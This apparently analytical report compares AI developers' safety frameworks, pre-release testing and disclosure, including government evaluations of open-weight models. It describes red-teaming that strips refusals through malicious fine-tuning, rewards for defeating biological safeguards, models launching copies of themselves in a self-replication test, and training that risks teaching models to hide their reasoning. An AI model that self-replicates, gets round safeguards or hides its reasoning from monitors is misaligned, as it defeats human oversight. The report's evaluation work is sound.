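Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than their tests did, and that in some areas they relied on benchmarks because they lacked comprehensive trials with people. Their list of risks may also miss new ones. Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers not already on a list, can reduce this problem. In its criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI gives developers credit for such testing, and more credit if they explain why their testers have enough time, access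 and expertise.

### The laboratory's own models

Neither analysis includes any of the laboratory's own Intern models. Intern-S1, which the laboratory released in July 2025, is an obvious candidate for tests of biological and chemical risks because it specialises in science, including chemistry and biology.

The first analysis covered only models available by 10 July 2025, which may explain why Intern-S1 is missing, although a developer can test its own model before releasing it. The deadline for the second analysis was 31 January 2026, about six months after Intern-S1's release. Cost is not a convincing explanation either, because the project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, links to a free toolkit with more than 25 safety datasets, including benchmarks from the laboratory's own risk analyses.

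Intern-S1 builds on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The laboratory tested other Qwen3 models, but those results do not apply to Intern-S1 because further training on scientific material can add hazardous knowledge or weaken a model's refusals.

The two analyses provide no evidence that the laboratory assessed its Intern models against its own zones before publishing their weights, though it may have tested them privately. If it had assessed Intern-S1 and the model had scored like most of the others, Intern-S1 would have been in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory would have had to explain how publishing the weights counted as controlled deployment.

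So far the laboratory has used the framework more like a testing institute than a developer. The framework could still affect other developers, because Zhou's position in China's main standards body could help turn yellow and red lines into national standards.

### G42's framework

G42 wrote its framework for its own models, with help from SaferAI and METR. The framework has two capability thresholds, one biological and one cyber. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that are substantially more damaging. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

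G42 starts by testing its models on public and in-house benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below that threshold too. If the benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 promises a more detailed evaluation. Its testers are supposed to use techniques such as further training to overcome refusals, and may test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages.

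The presumption is sensible for a company behind the frontier, because it lets the company skip a full evaluation when a stronger model has already proved safe enough. It works less well for specialised models. A biology model could score poorly on general questions and still be unusually good at designing proteins, so the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. G42 recognises part of this problem and says it needs to develop new measures for biological design tools.

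The thresholds are linked to two sets of safeguards, one against misuse of a model and one against theft of its weights.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures | No special measures; open release possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
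| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts to get around them | Security resists concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted attempts with state support | Security resists concerted attempts with state support |

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. This rule is clearer than the Shanghai framework's "controlled deployment". It also means that G42 can publish weights only at level 1, because the higher levels require protecting weights from theft, which is pointless once they are public.

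The higher levels are less well defined. Levels 3 and 4 set almost the same standard for security, and G42's summary describes level 4 only as "maximum security measures". The misuse safeguards at level 2 cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but there is no threshold for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. A model that was dangerous only in chemistry might therefore never trigger the safeguards. G42 already measures chemical risks on its public X-Risks Leaderboard, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East, so it has some basis for adding a chemical threshold.

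A governance board of four company officers oversees G42's framework. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board investigates breaches and refers serious ones to the company's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework. G42 also promised internal audits, annual outside reviews and a transparency report, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

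G42 published the first such report, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), in October 2025, eight months after the framework. It describes a committee that approves sensitive and frontier uses of AI, and a second that reviews products and can halt a project in extreme cases. G42 calls the second committee independent, meaning it has no conflicts of interest with the teams it reviews, but the committee is still part of G42. The highest body, an executive council, had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had done little by then.

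G42's executive council reports to a board chaired by the UAE's national security adviser and, when required, to shareholders that include the state fund Mubadala. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous model earlier than a government that relies on public reports. It is unclear whether it would then want more caution or faster development. The security levels are meant to prevent theft, so they would not restrict what the owners do with a model.

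### TII and the Falcon models

TII signed the Seoul commitments but has not published a framework. Its public statements about safety are mostly general, and those cited here include no test results. Its chief executive, Ray O. Johnson, told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi's research was "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". CXO Insight ME reports that the licence for Falcon 3, a family of models from December 2024, includes an acceptable use policy. TII's documentation for Falcon 180B, its large model from 2023, recommended that users add their own guardrails before deploying it in production.

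TII's best defence is that its recent models are small. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced Falcon-Emirati on 6 October. The model has 7 billion parameters, and TII designed it to understand the Emirati dialect and its cultural context, according to Aletihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is more than 300 times larger. A months-long trial of whether Falcon-Emirati helps people make pathogens would probably be a waste of money. It would be more useful to check whether the model refuses harmful requests in dialect as reliably as in standard Arabic.

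The defence is weaker for Falcon H1R, another model with 7 billion parameters. Aletihad reports that it rivals and often outperforms larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Qwen3 32B, along with three models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the self-replication experiment, Qwen3 32B launched at least one new copy in every run.

Model size was a poor predictor of behaviour in that experiment. Qwen3 8B launched copies in 60% of runs, while Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B never did. Llama 3.1 8B failed at the first step, as one might expect of a small model. Small models do store less specialist knowledge, so Falcon H1R may know little about pathogens even though it reasons well. A few days of benchmark tests could help show how much it knows, and TII could publish the scores with the performance figures it already advertises. G42's rule for weaker models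 shows that a developer can adopt such a policy without promising expensive trials for every release.

### Other publicly funded models

Abu Dhabi has a third public developer, the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In September 2026 it released six K2 Horizon models with their training data and code, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports that one of them can run on a watch. Publishing the training data helps researchers investigate a model's safety because they can search the data for hazardous material, which they cannot do with weights alone. However, it does not show what the developer checked before release.

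Switzerland's Apertus models show what a public developer may test for when severe risks are not its main concern. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the models in September 2025, and the larger one has 70 billion parameters. According to the technical report, the team filtered toxic and personal material out of the training data and trained the models not to recite text word for word. The team also measured how much text the models had memorised and ran benchmarks for problems such as bias and toxicity. These tests address privacy, copyright and everyday harms, which is a reasonable priority for models well behind the frontier.

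AI Singapore, a national research programme, did less safety work on version 3 of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages. It tested whether the models could recognise toxic text, which is different from refusing to write it. In the model cards, it warned that the models had "not been aligned for safety" and told developers to do their own safety training. AI Singapore had built the models by further training ones from Google and Meta, so they may have kept some of the original safeguards. The warning is at least candid, and users can act on it more easily than on a general assurance that a model is responsible. But leaving safety training to developers would be a poor approach for a more capable model.

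### Differences within the state-linked group

State-run developers differ from one another at least as much as they differ from state-backed companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published far more on severe risks than TII, though that work is about other developers' models. The Apertus team concentrated on data and privacy, and AI Singapore left safety training to its users.

Differences in capability explain some of this. A public laboratory that makes a small language model for one region has little reason to copy OpenAI's testing programme. But these differences do not explain why G42 has a framework and TII does not, since neither builds frontier models and G42's framework allows for weaker ones.

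The developers' purposes may explain their safety practices better than state ownership does. G42 sells AI services and has Microsoft as a shareholder, so it needs to reassure foreign partners that its governance is sound. TII gives its models away and reports to a government that wants to show national achievement, so it has more to gain from good benchmark scores than from safety reports. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute that helps shape Chinese standards, and testing other developers' models suits that role. If this is right, a government could improve its laboratory's safety practices by changing what it asks of the laboratory, without changing who owns it. Abu Dhabi could start by requiring TII to publish safety test results with each new Falcon model.

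## Safety testing before release

To test a powerful model thoroughly, a developer has to choose which risks to test for, measure dangerous capabilities, draw out the model's full ability, test its safeguards and let outsiders check the work. Benchmark scores for each new Falcon model would be only a start. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index has the fullest side-by-side record of how companies test their models.

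### How a serious test works

A developer starts with scenarios, and later steps cannot make up for a danger left out at this stage. A useful scenario specifies who might cause harm, what that person lacks, and how a model could supply it. For example, someone with basic laboratory training might want to make a known pathogen. Companies that publish results mostly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and deception by the model. One of the Institute's reviewers thought this list was too narrow and complained that companies do not explain how they chose the risks.

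The developer then measures what the model can do. Written questions are easy to administer, but a model that knows facts about viruses may be no help to someone whose experiment has failed. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5.5 three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts wrote. Twelve scientists with doctorates provided a human baseline, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. To test the model's cyberattack skills, OpenAI had it attack 15 simulated networks, with 16 trials on each.

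Testers can be reassured when a model does poorly on easy tasks, but they learn little about its limits when it solves them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a standard set of hacking challenges in single attempts, so testers can no longer use that set to distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic acknowledges that nearly all tests of this type are now too easy for the latest models.

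Models can often do more than they show in an ordinary conversation. To find the upper limit, testers give a model tools, more time to reason and repeated attempts. They also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, because otherwise they might mistake a refusal for an inability. The number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

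1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. The same model could therefore score 10% or 72% on the same task, depending on the scoring rule. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts on its professional-level hacking challenges, which reasonably approximates a patient attacker. Scores from two companies are comparable only if the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budgets match.

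Developers need to test safeguards separately, on the version that customers will use. Testers check how often the model refuses harmful requests, whether it keeps refusing under deliberate attack, and whether it still answers harmless questions. Meta's assessment found that, without safeguards, its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. Meta judged that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", a level at which its framework allows release.

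Some companies also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could defeat GPT-5.5's biological safeguards on all five test questions with a single method, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a comparable discovery. xAI's programme covers only conventional security flaws, not the behaviour of its models. The Institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

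Outsiders can also run their own tests or audit the company's. A company that designs its own tests has an incentive to make them lenient, because a bad result could cause an expensive delay. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies should give independent evaluators adequate time, information and computing power, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model has already proved as safe as a comparable one.

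Safety test results apply only to the version tested. The Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai released the version they had tested in their final round of evaluations. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round but described the changes.

### Open weights and hostile modification

Meta could argue that Muse Spark's safeguards offset its dangerous abilities because Meta runs the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model can't make that argument, since anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. That developer needs to estimate how dangerous the model could become after a capable and hostile user has modified it.

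OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. In biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises. They then compared the modified model with closed models and with open-weight models that were already available.

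The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "High" threshold in either area. The modified model was slightly better than existing open-weight models at some biological tasks but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for releasing the weights.

The test is useful because few attackers in 2025 had OpenAI's skill or computing power, so its modified model was a plausible worst case. But released weights can't be recalled and training methods improve, so an attacker in 2028 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could. The test also covered only two areas. The comparison with other open models is weaker evidence of safety than the comparison with the "High" threshold, because a new model can add little danger even when existing models are already too dangerous.

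An open-weight developer can carry out the other steps too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the American company's first open-weight model, which has about 501 billion parameters. The report's safety chapter covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as pre-deployment tests by two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across types of harm and stages of a conversation, and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are for the model as Reflection AI trained it, so they don't measure how a copy modified by a hostile user would behave.

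### What the nine companies report

The Future of Life Institute looked for published evaluations of each company's flagship model in five areas. A "no" in the table means that it found none, though the company may have tested privately.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
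| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: deception and sycophancy | Partly: the same tests |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | Only a general skills score | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
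| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

The first four companies also explain how they drew out their models' abilities. xAI mentions only that it tested versions without safeguards. A "yes" for xAI represents much less work than one for OpenAI, because xAI reports two cyber benchmarks, while OpenAI reports hacking challenges, simulated networks and open-ended searches for flaws in widely used software.

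The differences are just as large in testing by outsiders before release.

| Company | Outside testers | Longest continuous access | Most open access given | Payment | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Not specified | Pre-release versions, including the model's full written reasoning | Not specified | After company review and possible redaction |
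| OpenAI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government institutes, individual experts | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only model without filters | Offered to all; some decline | Free for tests of the released model; pre-release findings need approval |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Model with safety filters off | Yes | Company publishes its own summary and has the final say |
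| Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Not specified | Helpful-only model without filters | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai | None commissioned | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | No public mention | – | – | – | – |

Meta names the most organisations, but some of them did narrower work. Scale AI, for instance, checked how well the model resisted harmful requests, while Deloitte was one of four that helped with biosecurity, including designing tests and interpreting results. Anthropic names only the British institute, which tested cyber abilities and audited the model's behaviour for signs of misalignment. The number of testers is a poor measure of how thoroughly they tested or what they had time to find.

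Paying testers is less of a problem than letting a company control what they publish. Testing takes skilled labour, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind say that payment never depends on the findings. But a company that writes the only public summary can leave out an unfavourable result without changing the tester's report. OpenAI gives testers more freedom after a model is released, when their findings are too late to affect the decision to release it.

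Of the four companies at the bottom of the first table, Z.ai and Mistral have state backing and the other two do not, so state backing does not fully explain their lack of published evaluations. Open release does not fully explain it either, since Qwen 3.5 Max was a closed model and Reflection AI tested Beam extensively before publishing its weights. Chinese rules may explain part of the pattern. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but its section on what developers must evaluate narrows the focus to cyberattacks. This does not explain Mistral's lack of published evaluations, because Mistral operates under European rules.

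Some companies' practices have changed quickly. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found no outside testing of Meta's Llama 4. Meta's record has since improved under the same ownership, though the company also changed its AI leadership and stopped publishing its flagship model's weights. Google DeepMind did not name its testers at the time of that index. It now does, but the longest access it gives them has fallen from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks.

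By contrast, Z.ai and xAI disclosed less outside testing than they had before. In 2025 Z.ai reported that CAICT, the state-affiliated tester, had received a helpful-only version of GLM-4.6 and could publish without approval. For GLM-5 it reported that it had commissioned no outside tests. The Institute had changed the survey to ask about testers' financial and governance ties, so Z.ai may have interpreted the question differently, but a real decline is the simpler explanation. xAI had reported giving unnamed outsiders more than five weeks with Grok 4. It did not answer the 2026 survey, so there is no comparable information about Grok 4.1.

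### What the leading companies leave out

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for the flagship model the Institute assessed. Such a trial compares how well two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one without, do at a relevant task. It directly measures how much the model helps people, which benchmarks can only indicate indirectly. Anthropic ran two for its previous model, Opus 4.6, including one in which experts tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since the release of GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories ran one for the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, comparing novices who had access to several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet.

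An uplift trial measures how much a model helps someone harm others. Skipping one may be defensible when a new model is barely more capable than a model that has already been through a trial, but this becomes harder to defend with each generation because small improvements accumulate. Google DeepMind ran an experiment on manipulation with human participants, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their beliefs more than a non-AI comparison did. That experiment measured harm to the person using the model, so it was not an uplift trial.

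The Institute also found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations. Apollo Research can report whether it saw GPT-5.5 scheming, but that does not establish whether OpenAI designed its biology tests well or interpreted the results fairly. To judge that, a reviewer would need the test materials, the logs and permission to repeat some of the work.

Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. The audits will check whether a company followed its own framework, much as Anthropic's outside reviews already do. Auditors may accept a fee, but it may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the original.

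Outside tests may also come too late to catch risks from internal use. OpenAI told the Institute that its external tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, when the model might already have been able to sabotage research or leak information. The Institute says only OpenAI disclosed this timing, but its grading sheet also records that Meta's external tests finished before broad internal use. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's timing is unknown, so OpenAI's disclosure makes it look worse than companies that may do the same.

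### Three tests of GLM-5.2

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without permission. These tests provide a check on developers that disclose little, as Concordia AI's monitoring scores do. Governments have used this opportunity unevenly. According to an opinion article in Just Security by a former American diplomat, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has operated since 2023, published tests of only American systems until 2026. The diplomat also recalls that the US government tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but did not publish the results for months.

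Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within weeks, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, had downloaded the weights and run them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up properly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

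CAISI made this comparison with a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability (θ) equals a test's difficulty (δ), its chance of success is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then looks for an earlier American model with similar ability. On its published scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. The method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests, but it reduces many skills to one number.

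On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. One benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far models get towards building working attacks from 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Another consists of difficult hacking challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Hacking challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
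| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI found mixed results for GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known techniques for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI checked whether the answers were compliant and detailed, but not whether they were correct, so the biology result may overstate how much the model would help in practice.

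According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, and the model refused none of them. This conclusion is harsher than CAISI's but does not necessarily contradict it. SaferAI set offensive cyber tasks and biological tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, which are probably closer to CAISI's ten attack tasks than to its 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 seems more likely to refuse when a request states a harmful intention than when the work itself is dangerous.

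UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* focuses on capability. The institute gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those for experts with over ten years' experience. The model matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. UK AISI also ran it ten times on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

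In UK AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. The lag matters because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before similar abilities appear in models that no company monitors. UK AISI treats the simulated network result as weaker evidence than the results from the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. They also lack the active defenders that a well-protected organisation would have.

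Safeguards barely interfered with UK AISI's work on open-weight models, and cost was not much of an obstacle either. A full run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either of the two Claude models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was less capable but cost only $1.19, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint findings on 23 July, so governments and defenders had an outside assessment before the weights were due. UK AISI / CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not describe any arrangement with Moonshot, so it is not evidence that the company sought outside testing.

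| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Vulnerabilities on which the model achieved the most severe type of attack | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | None reported | 1 in 10 runs | 6 and 7 in 10 runs for the best two |

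Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, which shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended network on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

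GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's earlier one, perhaps because the set-ups differed. Small gaps on this benchmark should therefore carry little weight, but Kimi K3's eight-point lead is larger than that 2.6-point difference. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations.

### Missing tests or removable safeguards

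Weak results like these could mean that a developer did not test its model properly, or that open release made the safeguards ineffective however well it had tested them.

GLM-5.2 accepted all ten of CAISI's attack tasks with its trained refusals intact, so open release cannot explain the result. Z.ai could have found the same behaviour by setting similar tasks before 16 June. Kimi K3's results are even clearer on this point, because the institutes tested it before its weights were public.

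Open release explains some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and American models. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left on the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI run around their models. It added none to GLM-5.2, because someone running a downloaded copy would not have to use any. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which might have blocked more requests. Guardrails made a large difference in Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek, so much of the American models' lead in biology may come from filters, which open-weight developers cannot impose on downloaded copies.

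Comparing open-weight models with one another avoids this difficulty. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 without added filters. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to attempts to bypass its refusals or hijack it while it worked as an agent. Developers' training choices therefore still affect how an unmodified model behaves. Most users probably don't modify their models, so safety training has value even though a determined attacker can undo it.

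A developer may also have tested its model, seen the weakness and accepted it. Security professionals develop attacks to check their own systems, and a company may not want its model to refuse to help them. Z.ai published no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the problem or accepted it. Z.ai was more open about GLM-5.3, warning of the model's hacking skills before it published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

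The most valuable pre-release test for an open-weight developer is the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because its result can still change the decision to publish. CAISI did not test any copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and UK AISI made no special effort to improve the model's performance. Their figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a worst case, and someone who trained GLM-5.2 specifically for cyberattacks might make it considerably more capable at them.

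## What developers disclose about safety

Publishing a model's weights, code and training methods helps different people than disclosing its risks does. Someone who wants to adapt a model needs the weights and a description of how the developer trained it. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model, or a government worried about cyberattacks, would find test results and records of past failures more useful.

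Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found public information about Moonshot's agent on only one of eight safety topics, tied for the lowest result among 30 agents. Anthropic keeps its weights private, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it at most three of 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind Claude 4. However, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was the only agent for which the *AI Agent Index* found public information on all eight safety topics.

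### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other people build on. Wan and colleagues score each company's flagship foundation model on 100 indicators, awarding a point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

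The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven wrote their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to help search for information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into replying.

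| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported an overall average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. The scores exaggerate the decline because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and the researchers added companies they had not scored before. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

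Open-weight developers used to be clearly more transparent than closed developers, mainly because they disclosed more about how they built their models. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), open developers earned 53% of the points for disclosing the resources used to build their models, while closed developers earned 9%. The scores were closer for disclosure about what happens after release, at 49% for open developers and 43% for closed ones. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that the median open developer scored 5.5 points higher than the median closed developer overall, and the same on use after release.

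The published averages for 2025 imply about 50 points for the five open developers and 35 for the eight closed ones. Most of the gap comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Without the three top scorers, open developers average 30 and closed ones about 29. Whether a company publishes its weights therefore predicts little about the rest of its disclosures. Its customers may matter more, since all three top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which often want documentation before they buy.

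A high score is also weak evidence of openness about risk. Indicators on risks, safeguards, monitoring and accountability make up only 25 of the 100 points, so a company could score 75 while disclosing nothing on those subjects. IBM must have earned at least 20 of the 25, yet it has no full framework for severe risks. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often report test results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model trained on the questions can score misleadingly well.

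The index excludes nonprofits and universities, and Z.ai did not respond to the researchers. Mistral is the only state-backed developer included, so the index offers almost no evidence about state ownership.

### What nine companies publish about risk

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets record several kinds of safety disclosure as of June 2026.

| Company | System prompts | Behaviour specification | Public reports on misuse | EU code of practice |
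|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for its apps | Yes | Three in 2025 | Signed |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Nine since February 2024 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | One, in January 2025 | Signed |
| Meta | No | Promised | None listed | Declined |
| xAI | Yes | No | None listed | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | No | No | None found | Signed |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | None listed | No public position |

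A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them, but leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two unauthorised changes in 2025, one causing political censorship and the other racially charged statements. It last updated the public collection in December 2025, so by June outsiders could not be sure that the published prompts were still in use.

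System prompts matter less for downloaded models, because whoever runs a copy can replace the prompt. But DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral also run their models as services, and none publishes the prompts for those services.

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to act, including when instructions conflict. Outsiders can use it to tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice. OpenAI's specification is about 28,000 words long and has gone through six versions since May 2024. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from companies that build on the model, and ranks those companies' instructions above users' requests. OpenAI also supplies test prompts for checking whether a model complies.

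The specifications developers publish can lag behind the ones they use in training. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from May 2023, contained 58 principles in about 1,200 words. In 2025 a user extracted a far longer, unpublished document from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. The company published a new constitution in January 2026.

When AI companies report misuse, they describe hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they caught, so the reports tend to reflect well on them. Companies reveal more when they report their own mistakes. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training, which risks teaching a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

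Companies also share some information only with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not name the companies or the types of incident.

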